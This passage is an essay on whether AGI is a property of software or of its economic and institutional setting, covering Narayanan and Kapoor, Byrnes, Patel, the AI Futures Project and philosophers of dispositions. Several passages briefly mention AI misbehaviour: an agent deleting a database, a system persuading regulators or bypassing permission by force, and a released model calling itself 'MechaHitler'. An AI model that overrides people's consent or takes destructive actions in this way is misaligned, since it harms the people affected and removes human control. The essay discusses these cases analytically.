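Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already made a similar argument about safety. *AI safety is not a model property* starts with phishing, the practice of sending emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email is an ordinary email. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees. So a developer who wanted to prevent a model from ever writing a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

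They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. So, with a few exceptions, they think it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. The best defences against phishing, for example, are email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

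The exceptions are content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented, and they agreed that this example fit their rule. They also said that the argument applies mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and bias.

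*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, objects that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or how people deploy it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply is sensible, but it is about where to put safeguards, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is about what the word "safe" applies to. Developers should train models to refuse certain requests, even if the number of people this protects depends on what else criminals can obtain.

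The phishing argument does rely on the model having little context. An agent that writes the email, builds the page behind the link and collects the passwords has all the context it could need. The argument is therefore weaker for whole systems than for models, although a criminal could still divide the job among several systems so that none of them has the full context. The medical researcher example does not have this weakness, because the system there lacks permission rather than information, and more context would not give it permission.

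In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two set out their general position. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. According to their later guide, the core of the position is that a long chain of causes connects a gain in capability to any effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many chances along the way to influence the result. In May 2025 the two argued that AGI is not a milestone, applying the same reasoning to the moment when a laboratory says it has built AGI.

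### Four kinds of progress

On 9 July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which he later published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Many people in AI expect that AI systems will start improving themselves, that this will soon produce AGI, and that AGI will soon produce superintelligence. Narayanan called this view "a little bit silly" and separated four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others.

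| Kind of progress | What it would involve | What stands in the way, according to Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems that build their own successors | AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at those whose results cannot |
| Humanlike AI | AI that resembles people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity | There are no clear tests of creativity, and systems do not refine their concepts while working on a problem |
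| Economically transformative AI | AI that changes how the economy works | Unreliable agents, old software, unwritten professional knowledge, regulation |
| Superintelligence | AI that leaves human abilities far behind | Some tasks have built-in limits, and people also improve when their tools do |

"Recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things, so a company that announced it might lead people to think it had achieved more than it had. The term could mean that a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan does not think this is very new. It could also mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into improving AI.

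Narayanan compared AI researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii. While the islands are far away, one name for all of them is enough, but as the ship approaches, the crew needs to say which island it is heading for. Geoffrey Irving made much the same point by comparing AGI to a region with blurred borders, except that Narayanan thinks there are several regions.

The claim that none of the four implies the others is fairly weak, because it requires only that each could happen without the rest. Forecasters want to know whether one makes another more likely, and here the four are surely connected. For instance, Narayanan expects self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient in the near future, and cheaper AI is easier to deploy. But the claim is still a useful reply to anyone who assumes the last three follow automatically from the first.

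Narayanan accepts one version of the claim that AGI is already here, in which AGI means economically transformative AI. "I happen to agree with it", he told the audience. He explained that the economic potential already exists and does not depend on any further capability milestone. Even if models stopped improving, people would gradually remove the barriers to using them, perhaps over a couple of decades.

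If today's models can transform an economy that has barely begun to adapt to them, as Narayanan concedes, then they already have what Morris and colleagues would call potential, and Morris and colleagues would say that potential is what counts. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 claim that, until AI has spread everywhere, nobody can know whether a system could automate real work even in theory. Narayanan could consistently reply that the potential belongs to the models together with all the products, training and rules that people have yet to create. But one could have said something similar about the models of 2023, so it would be hard to say why AGI is here now and was not here then.

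Reliability, one of the barriers on Narayanan's list, also fits the argument badly. He says that these barriers will not be solved in the lab, but his own team measured reliability with benchmarks. They tested whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its environment, and can tell when it has failed, and whether its failures are recoverable. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that capability scores leave out something employers need, but the missing element is mostly a property of the AI system. An agent that deletes a company's database is faulty, although recovering the data also depends on whether the company kept a backup.

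### Surroundings that people can change

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor joined the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani to announce a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They describe two opposite mistakes. One is to believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. The other is to treat existing professions, firms and rules as fixed and insist that the technology fit around them.

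They now criticize the second mistake about as much as the first. When somebody observes that AI may discover drugs quickly but that clinical trials will still be slow, they agree, but say that this is only a starting point and that the analysis should next ask whether testing can become faster.

This changes how one might read the medical researcher example. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor presented the ban on AI systems experimenting on people as settled. Quicker drug testing is a long way from lifting such a ban, but if institutions are open to reform, what an AI system may do in a trial can change in stages. Each stage would bring the same software closer to doing the researcher's job. If AGI describes the world, legislation could bring it nearer even in a year when no laboratory released anything.

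Some people who have long treated AGI as a property of systems, including Legg, who helped to write "Levels of AGI", are also paying more attention to the economy. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how they transform the economy. In a summary of the work, Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, writes that "the solo AI agent is the wrong economic object". In this account, the economy is transformed when organisations that use agents compete with one another. The transformation depends on the agents' individual skills, such as coding, and also on how well they work together, which most benchmarks do not measure.

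This position falls between the two views. The economy determines which abilities matter and how much of each is enough, but these are still abilities of AI agents, and a laboratory could in principle test for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to isolated tests would then be an objection to testing one agent at a time.

### The claim that intelligence itself is social

Narayanan and Kapoor call capability intrinsic. Other critics go further than they do and argue that intelligence is never the property of an isolated thing.

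In 2021 Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social and relational. They wanted researchers and funders to shift from autonomous general intelligence to technology that helps people cooperate, and their models included Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have criticised AGI definitions as individualistic because they treat intelligence as a trait of a single mind by itself. They add that choosing which abilities count as intelligence is a social and political decision, even when engineers present it as a technical one.

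This view is easy to understand because people do hardly any valuable work alone, yet Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind only two of the hundred points on their AGI scale.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) presents an even stronger, philosophical version of this view. Citing Ryle, Fenoglio argues that the idea of AGI rests on a category error. When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless, she commits herself to that claim. The patient can ask for her reasons, other doctors can challenge them, and she faces consequences if she was careless. When a language model produces the same sentence, it makes no such commitment. The people who use the sentence decide whether it is correct and are responsible for what happens as a result. Fenoglio holds that understanding and judgment exist only within practices of this kind, so intelligence is not a capacity that engineers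 could separate from people and move into machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a laboratory cannot test software for a property of the economy. Fenoglio describes a different category error, which is to treat intelligence, in the sense that matters, as something software can have on its own if it performs well enough.

The social claim explains why testing a system in isolation from people may measure the wrong thing. It also raises the question of whom to compare the system with, since professionals have colleagues, reference books and now AI. The claim also gives a reason to worry about responsibility. If a system cannot be held responsible for what it produces, somebody else has to be, and organisations should decide who before they rely on it.

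Fenoglio's criterion concerns a participant's position in a social practice, and no behavioural evidence can satisfy it. Fenoglio acknowledges this and regards it as a strength of the account. A system could do all the paperwork, diagnosis and legal drafting in Europe and still not be intelligent in this sense. The criterion is therefore of very little use to anyone who cares about AGI because of its effects, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's starting point. It also would not help a safety tester who wants to know, before release, whether a system can deceive people.

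Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required kind of position. If they could, a machine might come to count as a participant because people changed the rules, just as an AI system might become able to do a medical researcher's job because a legislature changed the law.

### What a trained system can take with it

Much of the case for the social claim rests on how humans became so capable. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, argues that general intelligence is not a property of computational architecture alone. The argument draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people differ from other animals because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations. On this account, the unit of adaptive intelligence is the "collective brain", not the individual mind. Narayanan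 similarly argued in Seoul that our learning and tools, not our biology, would make us seem superintelligent to a time traveller from the ancient world.

Even if all this is correct, a trained system may still have general intelligence, because an ability learned from other people can be kept after leaving them. Robinson Crusoe learned arithmetic from his society and could still do sums alone on his island. A language model has hardly developed apart from human culture, since it has learned from a very large share of what people have written.

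Henrich's account may even support the system view. If human intelligence depends on accumulated knowledge and tools, much of that can be copied, whereas software might never reproduce an intelligence that depended on some peculiarity of the brain.

Human beings are the only available example of general intelligence, and Bakshi recognises the danger of generalising from them. Bakshi therefore accepts a requirement only if *any* general intelligence would need to meet it. This is the right test, but Henrich's evidence alone is not enough to satisfy it. The evidence shows how one species acquired its abilities, and we cannot infer what something needs in order to continue from how it arose.

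One reply is that much of culture is never written down. Narayanan counts the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers among the barriers to using AI. Lacking this knowledge seriously limits present systems, but it is a gap in what they have learned, and developers can try to fill it. Another reply is that culture keeps changing. Crusoe's knowledge of English politics was soon out of date, although his arithmetic stayed correct throughout his exile. The knowledge in a model with fixed weights also goes out of date. The model's harness can let it search the web, but the model then depends on people continuing to write things worth finding.

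The comparison with Crusoe also leaves open how much knowledge and skill the system itself must have, which depends on what AGI means. If AGI means matching one educated adult, the system needs only about as much as Crusoe had, and he could not have built the ship that brought him. If it means outperforming people at most of the economy's work, the system must compete with people organised into firms and professions, whom no individual has ever matched.

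Showing that intelligence is social would not show that it depends on human institutions. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. They expect people to live and work in the same network. But a large group of agents that divided up its work inside one data centre would also be social, and one company could own it, test it and switch it off.

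A judge stranded on Crusoe's island would still know the law, but she could not sentence anyone, because her office exists only where other people recognise it. The same is true of licences and signatures, and Fenoglio is right that no amount of training would put any of these into a network's weights. But the judge is no less intelligent than before. She has lost something closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor call power, and their argument can account for that loss without making intelligence itself a social property.

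## The view that a capable enough system does its own adapting

Some writers grant that today's AI systems need a great deal of help from their surroundings but expect AGI to settle in as new employees do, only faster. New employees usually arrive with no standing in the firm and little idea of how it works, and most gain both standing and understanding within a year or so. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI needs new products, training and ways of organising work before it has large effects, but supplying these things is itself work that AGI should be able to do.

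### The immigrant and the new hire

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do. It can found and run companies, do research, learn new skills, and operate an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. Byrnes says nothing like this exists yet. A language model told to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn", but he sees that as a limitation of today's language models rather than of AI in general.

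Some economists say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into an economy. Byrnes replies that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants integrate "immediately", and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. An immigrant engineer who joins a firm learns its software, asks colleagues where things are, and works out which rules people actually follow, all without the firm rebuilding its office for her. If nobody will hire her, she may start a firm of her own.

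Byrnes thinks an education in economics leads people to classify AGI as "capital", like injection-moulding machines, when in many ways it is closer to labour. Somebody has to reorganise a factory around a new machine, while a new worker can do some of the reorganising. Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI could never reach an equilibrium, because demand would keep growing as more workers found more things to do, while the cost would keep falling as people made more AGI. This seems overstated, since a market can clear every day while supply and demand both grow, and chips and power stations take time to build. But the comparison with immigrants does not depend on the claim about equilibrium.

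In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted Byrnes's question under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). Patel thought AI's value outside programming was modest because the models lacked necessary abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job, and not because of slow diffusion, as others claimed.

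Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had lately been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a network for it. Patel thinks the reply missed the biologist's value, which is that she can learn each new task from a few words of explanation and some practice. Her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, she will have a different small task next week, and nobody would build a training pipeline for each one.

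Patel argues that a system that could do the same would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An employer that already trusted one copy of a system could start another.

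### The drop-in remote worker

Both arguments rely on the idea of a *drop-in remote worker*. The firm gives the system an email account, a login and a manager, as it would for an employee who works from home. The system reads messages, joins calls, fills in spreadsheets and asks questions when it is unsure. The firm does not need to redesign anything, because the system uses its existing channels as a person would.

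Companies hire people constantly, so if they could take on AI as a "drop-in worker" in the same way, the slow adoption of earlier machines might be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Such a system would need more than intelligence in the narrow sense. It would also have to remember last month's meeting, notice when a request is odd, and recover from its own mistakes without supervision.

Patel uses "AGI" for a system that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and infers from AI companies' sales that it had not arrived. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel argues that firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them, but that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. That estimate of the gap looks too high. Anthropic alone had revenue of $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's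 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, and ten thousand times that would be close to the world's annual output. A gap of roughly a thousandfold would still support Patel's conclusion.

A more serious problem with the inference is that we would expect low revenue both if the models were not able enough and if they were able but firms and regulators had not yet let them do the work. The exception for programming fits both explanations. Models were unusually good at programming, but programmers also need no licence, and a firm can test code before relying on it. Patel expects to keep discovering missing abilities for as long as revenue falls short. Anyone who always attributes low revenue to missing ability will never identify a case of slow diffusion, even if some exist.

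Patel put the argument to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a February 2026 interview. Amodei answered that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, and that a company still had to do a lot of selling. Amodei sees far more customers than Patel, but he heads an AI company and so has a reason to prefer explanations for slow sales other than flaws in the product.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, through automated AI research, but still holds to the point about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". This is better evidence than the revenue figures, because video editors need no licence, no ethics committee has to approve their work, and the customer here is eager to hand the job over. If the system still can't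 do the job, the fault is presumably in the system itself.

### What the immigrant already has

Immigrants do succeed in the way Byrnes describes. Lawfare reports that Institute for Progress research found at least one immigrant co-founder at 60% of the American companies on a recent *Forbes* list of 50 promising AI start-ups, although immigrants are only about 14% of the population.

However, they do not do it immediately, and the delay is often not due to a lack of ability. EIG's *Exceptional by Design* (2025), a report on skilled immigration to the United States, says that current visa routes make entrepreneurship "prohibitively difficult" and that even simple paperwork can take years. The founders on the *Forbes* list got through this process, but an equally gifted engineer whose visa application fails will not found a company in California.

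Once admitted, an immigrant also benefits from arrangements that societies developed for people over centuries. She can sign a lease, open a bank account and own shares. Strangers can judge roughly what she knows from her degree, and her former employer can give her a reference. If she cheats a customer, he can sue her, and a court can imprison her for a serious crime. People trust newcomers partly because newcomers have something to lose. An AI system has none of this in its own right, and becoming more capable would not change that.

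A human founder could register the company on the system's behalf, sign what it drafts and accept the liability, much as a professor might sign the forms for a drug trial that a system had designed. This would get the system into many markets. But every such company would need someone willing to answer for decisions they may not understand, and insurers and courts would have a say in whether that is acceptable.

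Patel's remark about starting another copy of a vetted system raises a similar difficulty. A good record earned by one copy is evidence about all of them, which is an advantage over people, but any hidden flaw is also present in all of them. A bank that installs a careless system may have ten thousand copies being careless at once, rather than one careless clerk. An employer might reasonably want a longer trial period for the system than for a clerk, even if the system did well at interview.

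### The AI Futures Project on the speed of diffusion

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and transforms the world within a few years. Its reply goes through the essay claim by claim, starting with the claims about diffusion.

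Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Safety was a major reason, and they expected consequential uses of AI to keep spreading slowly. The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. It points to the social network X, which released an untested update to its built-in AI. The AI called itself "MechaHitler", and the company briefly took it down. After it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

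The example does show that some companies will release almost anything. Whether everyone else has to keep up with the boldest adopters depends on what those adopters gain. If a reckless law firm wins cases at half the price, other law firms will have to follow, but a reckless social network doesn't put that pressure on a hospital.

The group also argues that people can adopt language models without going through institutions. An older hospital prediction tool needed a purchase, a contract, technicians and training sessions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their employer arranging it, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Models are general and humanlike enough that a lawyer can consult one as she would a paralegal. This is a strong argument against the view that adoption must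 wait for institutional approval. But a doctor who asks a model to check a treatment plan for warning signs still makes the decision and signs the prescription. The model can advise her without institutional approval because she holds the licence, so the same route would not let it replace her.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures like these. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it seldom, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and it expects the hours to rise anyway. That is fair, but it leaves open how else to measure the effect. The group also mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and jokes that if a tool of negative value spreads this fast, people will adopt a useful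 one even faster. That may be so, but if people eagerly adopt tools that slow them down, the number of users is weak evidence of how much work AI is doing.

The most important part of the reply narrows the question. The group's predictions need only three early adopters:

- **AI laboratories**, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI. Here Narayanan and Kapoor's worries about diffusion have the least force.
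- **Government**, where 51% of employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week. Officials who rely on AI could also let it influence the rules that govern AI.
- **The armed forces**. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis.

The group accepts that factories are harder, especially where they need new robots and a refitted plant. It thinks a superintelligence developed inside the laboratories would help with that too, and could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The argument therefore requires AI to improve so much in the few places where nobody obstructs it that the obstacles elsewhere stop mattering, even if hospitals and insurers are slow to adopt it at first. That depends on whether AI research can speed up without much outside help, which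 is a larger disagreement than the one about diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because, for safety, developers could extend each round of testing only a little beyond the previous one. They expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or organisations. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It sees no reason why AI should always need more data than a person does.

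The teenager example also shows the role of institutions, which the group may not have intended. She can learn to drive in twenty hours, but she may not drive alone until she reaches the legal age and an examiner passes her. Learning faster would shorten her lessons, but she would still have to wait until she was old enough.

### What both sides signed

In November 2025 three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

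Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines *strong AGI* as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, act on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. They could do virtually everything people do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. This is the same idea as the drop-in worker, but with the standard of an outstanding employee rather than an ordinary one.

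Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, though the *AI 2027* side adds that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. When AI takes over one task, the people who did it will probably move to another, and the remaining tasks will limit how fast the whole process can go. Industries will hand over work gradually, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the necessary interfaces and routines. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A model that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit Patel's videos fits these expectations fairly well.

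The signatories also agree that if strong AGI were "developed and deployed" within a decade, the world would not be normal. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving on to new tasks as old ones were automated, so people would no longer have other tasks to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This is a substantial concession to Byrnes and Patel, but the word "deployed" limits it to a world in which people have already let the systems work. The signatories do not say what would follow if a laboratory had strong AGI and most of the economy declined to use it.

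Narayanan and Kapoor think that case may not be possible. They hold that strong AGI, like any AGI, is "a joint property of the system and its environment", and that nobody will create it in a laboratory by making language models larger. Systems would have to acquire the missing abilities by working in the world and improving from the results, which limits how fast they could progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research, and treats today's systems as early signs of this. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor cite external limits to explain why they doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that AI systems able to improve themselves would make this more likely.

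"Joint property" can describe how a system gains its ability or what that ability consists of. The reason Narayanan and Kapoor give here supports only the first claim. A system might keep what it had learned from the world, as Crusoe kept his arithmetic. If so, a new firm could take on a copy as a drop-in worker, and Byrnes's argument would apply to that copy from the day it started.

In the statement, both sides also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making. The *AI 2027* side might relax this one day, after rigorous proof that a system was safe. So even those who expect AI to overcome the most obstacles want to keep some in place for now.

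### Going around the people who refuse

If an established insurance company refused to use a system as capable as the one Byrnes imagines, he would not expect the refusal to matter for long. When someone suggested to him that AI production might slow down because large organisations become bureaucratic, he replied that other firms would then produce the same thing with less bureaucracy and undercut the first. By the same reasoning, a new insurer run largely by AI could sell cheaper policies, take the old company's customers and put it out of business.

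Competition of this kind gets around reluctance much better than it gets around legal prohibition. A new insurer needs a licence just as an old one does, and a law requiring a human doctor to prescribe applies to start-ups too. Byrnes recognises a similar case, in which a firm holds a key patent, but does not expect patent law to hold internationally when so much is at stake. This prediction about governments may be right, since countries do compete, and one that allowed AI-run companies might grow fast enough to embarrass neighbouring governments. But Byrnes also allows, in the same essay, that regulation could keep some sectors expensive even while a new technology transforms the rest of the world.

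A more direct route is persuasion. Skill can partly win other people's consent if a system can write a better submission to the regulator, explain itself to nervous customers and find a compromise that a trade union would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, and asks whether somebody who knew only their native village could have predicted Ronald Reagan. But the prediction does not cover persuading people to act in their own interests, which matters most here. A legislature that legalised AI-run clinics might be serving its voters' interests, and if the clinics were cheap and good, persuading it would take no unusual skill.

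People can also notice that a system is trying to persuade them. A regulator who knows that the applicant is a very persuasive machine has reason to discount its arguments and ask for evidence that it cannot produce by talking. Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI's motives, points out that an AGI might not need to ask for permission. Economics courses teach that trade benefits both parties, but a strong enough party sometimes does better by killing people and taking what they have. A system that could do this would not depend on anyone's permission, but few people who hope for AGI have this kind of integration into the economy in mind.

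### Work, consent and waiting

Much of the disagreement is about which obstacles are work that a system could do itself, which are decisions that belong to other people, and which are things that take time. For example, a small bank might consider using an AI system as a loan officer with authority to approve loans alone.

| What has to happen | Kind of obstacle | What a very capable system could do |
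|---|---|---|
| Somebody learns the bank's files, forms and customers | Work | Read everything in an afternoon |
| The bank connects the system to its old loan software | Work | Write the connection, or use the screens as clerks do |
| The board agrees to let a system approve loans alone | Consent | Make a good case |
| The regulator accepts the arrangement | Consent | Prepare the application and answer questions |
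| Borrowers repay, or do not | Waiting | Test itself on old loans, then wait for the new ones to fall due |

Byrnes and Patel write as if most obstacles were like those in the top two rows, and they seem right about those rows. Banks pay consultants for years of this kind of work, and a true drop-in worker would do it for very little money. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, such as the ban on AI systems running drug trials by themselves, come mostly from the lower rows.

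The rows also affect one another. The board may refuse consent only because it wants to see a few years of repayments first. A system that found a reliable early sign of default would replace some of that waiting with work. Or a rival bank may start lending at half the cost, and the board may decide that its concerns were less serious than it had thought.

Greater capability therefore helps in every row, but by very different amounts. It could eliminate almost all the work. It could also shorten the waiting, though a borrower with a five-year loan still has five years in which to default. A board can give consent at one meeting or withhold it for a generation, and no one could predict which from knowledge of the system alone.

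## Whether an ability can be stated without naming its setting

Whether an AI system would approve loans well if a bank's board let it seems to be a fact about the system, unlike whether the board will let it. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a category error to test isolated software for AGI, but this claim is hard to defend if facts about software alone can include "it would do this well if people let it". Philosophers call such facts dispositions, and they disagree about whether a thing always keeps its dispositions when its surroundings change.

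### Fragile glasses and changed locks

A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor, and it is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* that glass can be brittle without ever shattering, and Barbara Vetter adds in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that a vase stays fragile inside bubble wrap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "capacity" among the words used for dispositions, although some dispositions, such as a quick temper, are hardly abilities.

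A vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though the wrap protects it from breaking. If AI systems' abilities are like fragility, a system that nobody deploys could still be able to do most of the economy's work without doing any of it.

Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that dispositions can be extrinsic. A property is *intrinsic* if any perfect duplicate of the thing must share it, and *extrinsic* if a duplicate might lack it. A key's shape is intrinsic, while its distance from London is extrinsic. A key that can open a certain front door loses that power when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed.

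Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, holds that all dispositions are intrinsic, partly because it seems that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Park notes that the philosophers Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis hold the same view.

For present purposes, both sides can be right about the key. It has the power to turn any lock whose pins match its notches, and it would have that power even if nothing else existed. It also had the power to open the front door of number 12, but that power depended on which lock the owner had fitted. When the lock was changed, the key lost the second power and kept the first.

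In OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work" refers to whatever work the economy happens to value, just as "the front door of number 12" refers to whatever door is installed there. Fixing the list of work at a particular date makes the phrase more like a description of a lock's pins, which specifies the lock without saying where it is installed.

An extrinsic property, one that depends on a thing's surroundings, is still a property of that thing. Whether a novel is a bestseller depends on what the public buys, so nobody can find out by reading it, but being a bestseller is still a property of the novel. In the same way, AGI could depend on the economy and still be a property of software. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right that a laboratory is the wrong place to look for it, but "category error" would be too strong if it means that software cannot have the property at all.

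Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) supplies another distinction that the joint view needs, between producing a result jointly and having an ability jointly. Following C. B. Martin, Lewis observes that two things may each be disposed to respond to the other, and produce the response together. Salt and water together produce the dissolving, but salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. So when Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, they need to show more than that good work is a joint result. A hospital and an AI system might shorten the waiting list together, each using an ability of its own.

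Lewis also describes a thing that lacks a disposition but would gain it as soon as the test began. "If you tested it, it would respond" is then true, although the thing does not yet have the disposition. An AI system that learned quickly at work could be like this. It might be unable to do accounts today, even though it would outperform accountants if a firm took it on. Byrnes would still call such a system AGI, because what matters to Byrnes is the ability to learn the job. A definition that lists finished skills would not count the system as AGI until it had learned them.

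### The pianist without a piano

A concert pianist on a train with no piano cannot play a sonata. Philosophers say that she has the *general* ability to play, which concerns what she can do across a wide range of circumstances, but lacks the *specific* ability, which depends on her present circumstances. Putting a piano on the train would give her the specific ability, but it would not help a passenger who never learned to play and so lacks both.

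The charter definition does not make clear which of the two it means. If "outperform" is about ability at all, it could be about what a system can do in general, or about what it can do in this economy, this year, with the laws and data access that it actually has. McKitrick's test of perfect duplicates helps to sort the readings. Take again the two countries that have identical systems but different laws:

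| Reading of "outperforms humans at most valuable work" | Could identical copies differ? | What the fact is about |
|---|---|---|
| It is doing most of that work, and doing it better than people | Yes, if only one country has deployed it | The world |
| It could do so here and now, under present laws and with present access to data | Yes, if the two countries' laws differ | The system and its surroundings |
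| It could do so given normal working conditions | No, once someone has fixed the list of work and the conditions | The system |
| It could do so under some conditions or other | No, once someone has fixed the list of work | The system, though the claim is very weak |

The medical researcher that is barred from running drug trials lacks a specific ability. The ban doesn't change its general ability, just as being on a train doesn't change the pianist's. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is therefore decisive on the first two readings but irrelevant on the third. However, a defender of the third reading has to say what normal working conditions are, and nobody has settled that for AI systems.

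### What it means for a model to try

The oldest analysis of ability is that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted this idea to machine learning models, which may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. They count a model as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task.

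One proposed test is to vary a question and see whether the model's answer changes only when it should. Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of 23 and 34, and it answers 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model whose user has told it to say 57 whatever the question will also give the right answer at first, but it will still say 57 when the numbers change. It is correctly following an instruction to repeat 57, so its right answer is no evidence that it can add.

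The full definition is that a model can do a task if there is *some* set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the trained network and count nearly everything else as background, including the prompt and the procedure for picking the next word. A bad prompt can then hide an ability, as poor light can hide an expert's skill at judging porcelain. They treat safety training similarly, since a model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech tries less often but would mostly still succeed if it tried. If a perfect filter blocked all such output, the model would keep its general ability to produce hate speech, but the product would lack the specific ability.

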